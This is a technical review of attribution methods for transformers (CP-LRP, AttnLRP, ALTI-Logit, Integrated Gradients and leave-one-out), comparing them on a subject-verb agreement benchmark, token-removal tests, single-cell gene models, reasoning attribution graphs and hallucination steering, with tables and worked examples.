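| GPT-2 (Small, XL) | 28,602 | Before the verb | 11 | 85.1% | 91.9%, 94.1% |
| Llama-3.2 (1B, 3B) | 28,629 | Before the verb | 11 | 89.4% | 95.4%, 95.6% |

The description of the attractors does not seem to fit every sentence. The paper shows heatmaps for the five sentences with the largest logit differences on Llama-3.2-1B, and in all five the subject is the last token before the verb, so no attractor can come between them. A method that favours the most recent token would score well on such sentences without identifying the subject. The paper does not report results by the distance between subject and verb, which would show how much this affects the scores.

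### Four measures of accuracy

The benchmark uses only sentences where the model chose the correct verb form. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, an earlier test from 2018, scored correct and incorrect predictions separately. Separating them makes sense because a model that chose the wrong form may have relied on something other than the subject.

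Arras and colleagues report four measures, each between 0 and 1:

- Top-2 accuracy is the share of sentences in which the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens.
- MRR rewards a method for ranking the subject close to the top.
- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the subject.
- Per-token accuracy counts a token as correct if it belongs to the subject and has a positive score, or lies outside the subject and has a zero or negative score.

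Three invented explanations of the same logit difference show how these measures can disagree. Method A has the scores from the previous table.

| Method | The | keys | to | the | cabinet | Top-2 | Reciprocal rank | Mass | Per-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.4 |
| B | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

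All three methods have perfect top-2 accuracy. Method B attributes the plural verb mainly to "cabinet", yet it has the best per-token accuracy because its small scores happen to be negative. Method C ranks the subject first but scores it only slightly higher than the other words, which only the mass and per-token measures penalise.

### ALTI-Logit

The comparison includes a method that the earlier LRP papers had not tested. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, introduced ALTI-Logit. It splits the logit into the parts that make up the residual stream at the last position:

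logit = embedding part + Σ attention parts + Σ MLP parts

If the attention weights and the normalisation's standard deviation are held constant, as in CP-LRP, each attention block's contribution divides exactly among the positions it attends to. The vectors at these positions already mix information from different input tokens, so ALTI-Logit estimates what proportion of each vector came from each token by multiplying the mixing proportions of all the layers below.

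In an example from the paper, attention draws on two positions, which add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The input word "upon" supplied half of the vector at the first position and a quarter at the second, so its score from this layer is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

ALTI-Logit is coarser than LRP, partly because it uses one proportion for a whole vector, even if the output depends on only part of it. Suppose tokens A and B contribute (1, 0) and (0, 1) to the vector at a position that adds 10 to the logit, and the output depends only on the first entry. ALTI-Logit assigns 5 to each token because they contributed equally to the vector. LRP tracks the entries separately and assigns all 10 to token A.

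ALTI-Logit also leaves the output of the MLP blocks at the last position undivided:

Σ token scores + Σ MLP contributions = logit

apart from biases. If an MLP block reads the subject's number from the residual stream and adds 3 to the difference between "are" and "is", those 3 units stay with the block. LRP would pass them back to the tokens that supplied the number. The omission affects this task directly, since Ferrando and colleagues found an MLP neuron in a twelfth layer that promoted singular verbs after singular subjects in two agreement datasets.

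Stopping at the MLP blocks makes ALTI-Logit a kind of partial pass, with the usual protection against errors from the steps it skips.

### Results by model family

Arras and colleagues computed CP-LRP, which they call LRP, and AttnLRP with their modified version of Gradient×Input. They extended ALTI-Logit to Llama but not to BERT, because BERT normalises after each block and the method would have needed a major redesign. In the next table, "Gradient" means the size of the gradient at each token, so its scores are never negative. The table shows top-2 accuracy.

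| Model | ALTI-Logit | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient | Gradient×Input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | – | 0.688 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.560 | 0.641 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.867 | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
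| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.614 | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

No method was best on every model. AttnLRP led clearly on Llama. ALTI-Logit led on GPT-2, where CP-LRP also did better than AttnLRP. On BERT-base, the plain gradient tied with AttnLRP and had a slightly higher MRR (0.718 against 0.705), but it fell behind on BERT-large.

The order of some methods depends on the measure. On GPT-2 Small, CP-LRP put 36.7% of its positive relevance on the subject and ALTI-Logit put 34.2%, although ALTI-Logit ranked the subject higher. On Llama-3.2-3B, CP-LRP had better top-2 accuracy than ALTI-Logit but a lower relevance mass (24.1% against 26.6%). AttnLRP scored highest on Llama in top-2 accuracy, MRR and relevance mass.

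Special tokens account for some of ALTI-Logit's poor results on Llama. In the published heatmaps, it gave high scores to the start-of-text marker as well as the subject. Models often direct spare attention to this marker, and Tan and colleagues exclude such tokens when they rescale their scores. Top-2 accuracy still counts a result as correct if one other token outranks the subject, but the other measures penalize this.

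Per-token accuracy was uninformative. Gradient×Input scored best, between 0.497 and 0.608, but random signs score about 0.5. The plain gradient scored 0.041 on BERT because it gives every token a positive score, so only the subject tokens count as correct. Arras and colleagues conclude that it is wrong to assume relevance must change sign at the edge of the subject.

Scores were generally lower on BERT than on the other models. Arras and colleagues attribute this to tokenizers that produce longer inputs. A more likely reason for the longer inputs is that BERT receives the whole sentence, while GPT-2 and Llama receive only the part before the verb. BERT's inputs therefore contain more tokens that could score higher than the subject.

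They could not explain why the methods ranked differently across model families. The gated MLP blocks are a plausible reason for AttnLRP's advantage on Llama, since the rules for gates accounted for a large part of its gain in earlier tests. But gates cannot explain why AttnLRP beat CP-LRP on one of BERT and GPT-2 and lost on the other, because neither model has them. The leave-one-out comparison by You and colleagues also showed that the BERT result does not hold in every test.

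### The grammatical subject and the word the model used

The main objection to the benchmark is that its labels come from grammar, while the scores are supposed to explain the model. In "These reports about the artist are", the word "these" shows the number as clearly as "reports" does. BERT can also use cues after the verb, such as "tools" in "The keys to the cabinet are useful tools". If a model relied equally on "these" and "reports", an accurate explanation would divide the relevance between them and score worse than one that assigned it all to "reports". SpaCy's parser produced the labels, so it would get a perfect score without using any information about the model.

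Ferrando and colleagues had noticed this problem in the sentences that Yin and Neubig used, and dropped two sets in which many sentences resembled "Many people have", since the model could have used either "many" or "people". Arras and colleagues did not filter their Wikipedia sentences for such cues.

They argue from the models' accuracy and the presence of attractors (nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb) that the evidence for the correct verb form should be concentrated on the subject. This rules out some shortcuts. The models were right at least 91.9% of the time, whereas always choosing the plural would be right about 67% of the time, and following the nearest noun would usually fail wherever there is an attractor. But the models could still use "these" or "many", which agree with the subject.

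Arras and colleagues also acknowledge that the parser makes mistakes and that the sentences contain typing errors, but they don't expect these to noticeably affect the comparison between methods. That is reasonable for random errors, which should lower every method's score, but not for systematic ones. According to Arras and colleagues, the agreement test of Ferrando and colleagues had labelled the first subject in each sentence, even if it belonged to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's MRR on GPT-2 Small was about 0.60 with those labels and 0.81 with the corrected ones. This gap is larger than the one between ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP on the same model (0.81 against 0.63).

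A low score for the expected word can mean that the method missed it or that the model ignored it, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Tan and colleagues treat such scores as evidence about the model. When Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma despite an instruction not to use any, AttnLRP gave the word "commas" no negative relevance. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word had clearly negative relevance, meaning that it counted against the comma. They concluded that the smaller model had given the instruction too little weight. Arras and colleagues instead assume that the model used the right word, so they treat a low score as a fault of the method.

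The benchmark can still detect methods that fail badly. In GPT-2 Small, Gradient×Input found the subject no more often than random scores did. Alternative cues probably don't explain this, because ALTI-Logit found the subject in 87% of the same sentences. None of the tested methods contains any information about grammar, so a hit rate far above chance must come from the model's computations or from a bias towards certain positions. Smaller differences between good methods are harder to interpret, because they could reflect how a method treats cues outside the subject.

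Pairs of prompts could test the assumption directly. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compares prompts that differ only in the subject pronoun and the matching verb form, and uses activation patching to find the attention heads that carry the difference. Similar pairs could be used to screen the Wikipedia sentences by changing only the subject's number and keeping a sentence only if the model's preferred verb form also changes. This would show that the subject is a cause of the model's choice, although other words could also have contributed.

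## Testing token scores by removing tokens

The agreement benchmark requires someone to decide in advance which word the model should have used. Removing tokens avoids this by measuring how the model's output changes. In the simplest version, leave-one-out (LOO), a token's score is how much the output drops when that token is removed. LOO takes an extra run of the model for every token, so a method that estimated the same scores in one backward pass would save a lot of computation. You et al. tested whether AttnLRP and CP-LRP do this. They suspected that AttnLRP's rules for products and for the softmax introduce errors.

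### One function, two sets of scores

Leave-one-out (LOO) scores depend only on the model's outputs, so two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores. AttnLRP violates this property, called implementation invariance, because it splits relevance equally between the factors of a product. You et al. show this with the function f = x₁x₂x₃ at the point (2, 3, 4).

One network multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃. In the backward pass, x₃ gets 12 and the product x₁x₂ gets 12, which splits into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. Another network multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, so x₁ gets 12, while x₂ and x₃ get 6 each. The table also shows the scores that two other methods would give.

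| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient×Input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| LOO (each input set to zero) | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Gradient×Input matches the leave-one-out (LOO) scores exactly here, but its scores add up to three times the output. No method that conserves relevance could match these LOO scores, because removing any one of the three factors makes the product zero, so each factor's LOO score equals the full output. At best, such a method could get the proportions right, as Integrated Gradients does.

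A poor explanation can also easily be invariant. A rule that always passes all the relevance to the right-hand factor, as CP-LRP does with the value vectors in attention, gives x₃ all 24 units in both networks. Regrouping the product therefore makes no difference, but x₁ and x₂ get nothing.

Earlier work had found similar violations elsewhere. According to You and colleagues, a 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues showed that rearranging the ReLUs in a network could change its LRP scores. Later papers found the same problem with batch normalisation, a step common in image networks, and solved it by merging that step into the layer before it. The products in transformers can't be fixed this way. But merging two of a transformer's purely linear layers into one leaves the scores unchanged under the basic rule, because the rule gives the same scores as Gradient×Input there.

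### Regrouping attention

In ordinary attention, the softmax sits between the two matrix products, so nobody can regroup them. Some models use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and can compute the same result in two orders:

(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

The second order takes less computation for long texts, so an engineer might well switch to it. Switching would change the model's AttnLRP scores without changing its answers.

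You et al. measured this change with two small networks that had the same weights but used different orders. The networks classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with about 85% accuracy. The researchers compared the pixel scores using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for no linear relationship.

| Method | Between the two networks | With LOO, first network | With LOO, second network |
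|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

AttnLRP gave two noticeably different sets of scores for the same function, and both were only weakly related to the effect of removing a pixel. Integrated Gradients was perfectly consistent but tended to disagree with leave-one-out results, so consistency did not make its scores accurate.

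The correlations with LOO need some caution because the researchers first rescaled each set of scores to sum to one. If a set has a negative total, dividing by that total reverses the sign of every score. Suppose three tokens have LOO scores of 3, −1 and −3 and relevance of 3, −1 and −1. The correlation is 0.94. After rescaling, the LOO scores become −3, 1 and 3 while the relevance stays the same, and the correlation becomes −0.94. If the code follows the description literally, some of the low and negative averages may come from such reversals. The 0.79 still shows the violation, because the two networks should have had identical scores.

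### Results on BERT

For text, You et al. used two public sentiment classifiers based on BERT-base, one trained on single sentences from SST and the other on full-length reviews from IMDB. They removed a token by masking it so that no other position could attend to it, then recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. The deletion gap in the next table is the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves, so higher is better.

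| Method | SST, correlation with LOO | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with LOO | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlated with LOO far more strongly than AttnLRP, but AttnLRP had a slightly larger deletion gap. On IMDB, the two methods correlated almost equally with LOO, and CP-LRP had the larger deletion gap. According to the paper's introduction, CP-LRP does worse than AttnLRP on deletion measures, but this is true only on SST.

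In the LOO row, ranking tokens by the measured effect of removing each one gives a smaller deletion gap than either LRP method, and on IMDB the gap is less than half as large. Although LOO and deletion curves both remove tokens, they favor different explanations, so a method that reproduced LOO perfectly would score worse than either LRP method on the deletion test.

Part of the difference on IMDB comes from how many tokens were removed at once. To save time, the researchers built the IMDB curves by removing blocks of 16 neighbouring tokens, while LOO always removed one token. The effect of removing one token is a poor guide to the effect of removing 16 together.

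### Layer by layer

You et al. then applied CP-LRP's attention rule to some layers of BERT and AttnLRP's to the rest, to find out in which layers the choice of rule mattered.

| Layers with fixed attention weights | SST, correlation with LOO | SST, deletion gap | IMDB, correlation with LOO | IMDB, deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
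| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 10–12 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 6.72 |
| 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, nearly all the improvement in correlation came from the upper half of the network. Holding the weights fixed in layers 7–12 alone worked slightly better than holding them fixed in every layer. The researchers conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and late layers, several of which spread their attention more evenly.

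Even attention can produce a large linearisation error. Suppose a head reads values of 2 and −1, both with attention scores of 5, so each gets half the attention and the output is 0.5. If the first score is lowered to zero, the output falls by 1.48, whereas linear extrapolation from the softmax derivative gives a fall of 3.75.

The IMDB results fit this conclusion less well. Fixing the weights in the last three layers lowered the correlation with LOO from 0.25 to 0.21, and the best correlation, 0.30, came from fixing roughly the first seven to nine layers. But fixing those last three layers accounted for nearly all of CP-LRP's advantage in the deletion gap.

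The ablation also shows that the deletion gap is unstable on SST, where switching the rule in layer 1 changes it from 0.98 to 0.79. The difference of 0.04 between AttnLRP and CP-LRP is much smaller and can't support a ranking of the two methods. The difference in correlation, 0.52 against 0.22, grows steadily as more of the upper layers change and is much more convincing.

It is less clear that the softmax is the cause, because CP-LRP's rule also stops halving the relevance of the values. Keeping the halving but discarding the half that would have gone to the softmax could separate the two effects.

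You et al. acknowledge that, apart from the algebraic example, they studied only BERT and one small linear-attention network, with one set of LRP rules. They also note that masked texts may be unlike the model's training texts, and they do not propose a better rule. BERT also has no gated MLP blocks. Llama-3.1-8B does, and the results of Jantsch et al.'s path-weight experiment on that model clearly favoured AttnLRP.

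### What masking measures

In the earlier attention example, with values of 2 and −1 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, CP-LRP gives the two positions 1.4 and −0.3, while their LOO scores are 2.1 and −0.9. The gap arises because the softmax shares a masked position's weight among the others. Masking the first position removes its contribution of 1.4, but it also raises the second position's weight from 0.3 to 1. The second position then contributes −1 instead of −0.3, which lowers the output by another 0.7. In general,

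LOOᵢ = Aᵢ · (vᵢ − average of the other values)

where Aᵢ is the attention weight, vᵢ is the value, and the average uses the weights of the remaining positions. For the first position this gives 0.7 × (2 − (−1)) = 2.1, and for the second 0.3 × (−1 − 2) = −0.9. CP-LRP's score is Aᵢ · vᵢ, or Aᵢ · (vᵢ − 0). Both compare a value with something neutral, but for CP-LRP that is zero, while for masking it is what the head would have read instead.

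The two can therefore differ widely when all the values have something in common.

| Values | Output | CP-LRP | LOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 1.1 | 1.4 and −0.3 | 2.1 and −0.9 |
| 3 and 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 and 0 | 2.1 and −0.9 |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 3.5 and 1.5 | 0 and 0 |

In the second row, both values are higher by 1. This changes the CP-LRP scores but not the LOO scores, because the difference between the values is the same as before. In the last row, both positions provide the same information, so removing either one makes no difference. CP-LRP still divides the output of 5 between them, which correctly shows where the information came from but doesn't predict the effect of a removal.

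The formula covers a single head with one query. In a full model, masking a token also changes the vectors at other positions, and these changes add up over the layers.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The result of a removal test depends on how the researcher removes the token. In the same example, suppose the matching scores are 0.847 and 0, and a token with a zero embedding has a matching score and value that are both zero.

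| Way of removing the token | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero and keep the attention weights | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Set its whole embedding to zero | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| Mask it | 2.1 | −0.9 |

CP-LRP matches the first row by construction. Achtibat and colleagues used the second kind of removal on Llama 2, and You and colleagues used the third on BERT, so their conflicting conclusions about the two methods come from different tests.

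With all three kinds of removal, the output may also change because the altered text is unlike the model's training data, even if the missing word didn't matter. Replacing the word with a plausible alternative avoids this problem, but then the test measures only the difference between the two words. If "superb" replaces "excellent", the output hardly changes, even though "excellent" was decisive.

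Taking the difference between the two deletion curves partly corrects for the effect of gaps in the text. If gaps lower the output by the same amount whichever tokens are missing, the drop appears in both curves and cancels. It doesn't cancel if some gaps are more disruptive than others, for example because they break the sentence's grammar.

### Redundant tokens and interactions

Redundancy between tokens can make leave-one-out (LOO) scores do badly on token-removal tests, even though LOO itself works by removing tokens. Suppose a classifier reads "Great acting and a wonderful script". It adds 3 to the positive logit if the text contains "great", "wonderful" or both, and 0.5 if it contains "acting". The other words add nothing, so the logit is 3.5.

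| Explanation | "Great" | "acting" | "wonderful" | Logit after one, two and three removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOO | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Equal credit for the two words of praise | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5, 0.5, 0 |

Leave-one-out (LOO) gives the two most important words a score of zero because either word alone is enough to keep the logit unchanged. Splitting the relevance between them disagrees with LOO, but it makes the logit fall sooner when the most relevant words are removed first. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict, which is consistent with the large difference between LOO and the LRP methods on IMDB. You et al. likewise suggest that related words in the longer texts may have kept CP-LRP's advantage in correlation small.

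The opposite problem arises when words have an effect only in combination. In "not good", removing either word changes the meaning completely, so both can have LOO scores as large as the whole effect. The product x₁x₂x₃ is an extreme case, because setting any one factor to zero makes the whole product zero. A single score per token, from either LRP or removal, can't show that the effect belongs to the combination. You et al. cite theoretical work that found scores for individual inputs cannot faithfully explain polynomials with correlated inputs and recommends scoring groups of inputs instead.

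Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, show what group scores can add. They studied models that read the activity of many genes in a cell and identify the type of cell. Biologists recognise cell types by marker genes, but closely related types share some markers. The researchers used an extension of LRP that follows relevance along chains of interacting inputs and then adds up the chains that involve the same set of genes:

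f(x) = Σ μ(L)

Here L is a set of genes and μ(L) is the relevance of exactly that set. For the product x₁x₂x₃, an ideal decomposition of this kind would assign all 24 units to the set {x₁, x₂, x₃}.

The study compared two totals for the shared markers. One included every set with at least one of these markers, and the other included only sets made up entirely of them. For four pairs of T-cell types, the total for sets made up entirely of shared markers stayed close to zero, while the other varied widely and often favoured one type. The shared markers seem to help the model only in combination with other genes, which a ranking of single genes would not show. The masking tests checked the scores of single genes, not of these sets.

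### Masking genes in single-cell models

The same study includes a newer removal test of LRP itself. One of the models tested, Cell2Sentence, turns a cell into a list of gene names, sorted from most to least active, and passes it to a language model, either Pythia or Gemma 2. Another, scGPT, is a transformer built for gene data. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze each model, trained a linear classifier on its last layer and traced the classifier's logit back to the genes. They then masked genes in order of relevance and measured the gap between the two deletion curves.

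| Method | Cell2Sentence, Pythia-410M | Cell2Sentence, Gemma2-2B | scGPT, blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with fixed attention weights | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| LRP with AttnLRP's attention rules | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient×Input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.017 | −0.002 | 0.885 |
| Random scores | 0.013 | 0.005 | −0.008 |

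Both versions of LRP beat every other method on all three models, although Integrated Gradients came close on Pythia. AttnLRP's rules beat fixed weights by 7% on Pythia and 4% on scGPT, but fixed weights won by 15% on Gemma 2. The results have no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Gemma 2 has gated MLP blocks, as Llama does, so gates alone can't explain why AttnLRP does better on some models.

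The researchers used this metric to pick the best combination of rules for each model. This is sensible for studying the model, but the winning scores slightly overestimate how well LRP would do on new data. "LRP" therefore also refers to three different sets of rules in the study's later results.

A second experiment used a model that combines scGPT with a smaller transformer, STATE, to predict how a cell responds when someone alters one of its genes. Masking genes by relevance again produced a clear gap of 0.491 or 0.508, depending on which cells the relevance covered. Replacing AttnLRP's attention rule with fixed weights in STATE hardly changed the ranking of the genes, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946. STATE has only two transformer layers, so differences between the rules could not accumulate much.

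The researchers also removed the input that identifies the changed gene. The correlation between predicted and actual responses fell from 0.506 to 0.035. The relevance assigned to this input had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the size of the changes in the output. Removing an entire input complements removing single tokens, because no part of the input remains to compensate for what was removed.

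Removing tokens also helped with a problem from the agreement benchmark, where a low score for the expected word may come from a flaw in either the method or the model. This experiment used simulated data, so the researchers knew which genes regulated which others. LRP scores for the altered gene's normal activity recovered these links only modestly and did not show whether a link was positive or negative. Masking the gene recovered them only weakly or no better than chance, depending on the measure. Because two very different methods found little, it is more likely that the model made little use of this information than that LRP missed it.

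### Attribution through generated reasoning

The results of removing prompt tokens are harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The answer may depend mostly on an intermediate step, which in turn depends on the prompt. An LRP pass from the answer treats the model's earlier words as ordinary input tokens. Relevance that reaches them stops there, because choosing a word from a list of probabilities has no propagation rule. Tracing it further back requires a new pass from the logit of each earlier word.

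Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, combine such passes for any attribution method. Their framework, CAGE, records how strongly each piece of generated text depends on everything before it. It replaces negative scores with zero, rescales each row of scores so that it sums to one, and multiplies the scores along every path from the answer back to the prompt. If A is the table of rescaled scores and I is the identity matrix, the total influence is

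A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

where each term adds longer paths.

Suppose a prompt has two sentences. The model writes one reasoning step, which depends 80% on the first sentence and 20% on the second. The answer then depends 60% on this step and 40% on the second sentence. CAGE gives the first sentence 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and the second sentence 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. Counting only direct influence on the answer would give the first sentence 0.

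Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were listing facts from a prompt, arithmetic word problems and multi-step questions. They deleted prompt sentences from most to least important and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE beat the direct scores in all 120 comparisons. The average improvement was 11% to 16% in each group of tests, although some individual improvements were tiny. For the word problems, they also inserted irrelevant sentences and checked whether the scores covered all the relevant ones evenly. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons.

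None of this tested LRP. The five underlying methods were two that delete sentences, one that replaces them with plausible text, Integrated Gradients, and attention weights multiplied by Integrated Gradients. CAGE could use LRP instead, but it would discard evidence against a step. For example, it would convert scores of 3, −1 and 2 to shares of 60%, 0% and 40%. The shares would also add up to one even if most of the relevance had been lost before reaching the tokens.

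When Walker and Ewetz kept the negative scores by removing the clipping, and also removed the rescaling, some values grew explosively or changed sign repeatedly along the paths, and the deletion results got worse. They cite LRP as a precedent for suppressing negative signals. The z⁺ rule does suppress them, but the epsilon rule used in CP-LRP and AttnLRP does not.

### Relevance as a steering signal

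*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) used AttnLRP to change a model's behaviour. Models that accept images or sound sometimes describe things that are not there, and one suspected reason is that they rely too much on the text. Its method, LIME, computes the relevance of every input token before the model produces each word. It then slightly changes the keys and values inside attention so that the image or sound tokens get a larger share of the relevance. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones, and the changes are discarded after each word.

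LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older image and text model, hallucinated less. Its average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the objects in a photo rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. The share of sentences in its photo descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, though the descriptions also covered slightly fewer of the objects that were present.

These results show that increasing relevance on the image is a useful objective. They are only indirect evidence that the token scores are accurate, because the benchmarks measure the model's answers, not the scores. Another attribution method might have steered the model just as well. The main ablations don't test this, since they vary the strength and location of the changes but always use AttnLRP.

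The location of the relevance provides more direct evidence. In 100 photos that contained the object in question, the share of image relevance inside the object's bounding box rose from 27% to 35%, although LIME had no information about the object's location. For sounds, the share within the right time segment rose from 31% to 57%. However, high relevance in the right location doesn't prove that the model used that part of the input.

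Allouche and Keshet argue that LRP conserves relevance, so LIME can only move it between tokens. But AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge when they use it. The image's share could therefore also rise because the softmax or the biases absorb more of the text's relevance. Covering the object in the photo and running the model with and without LIME would show whether LIME makes the model depend more on that object.
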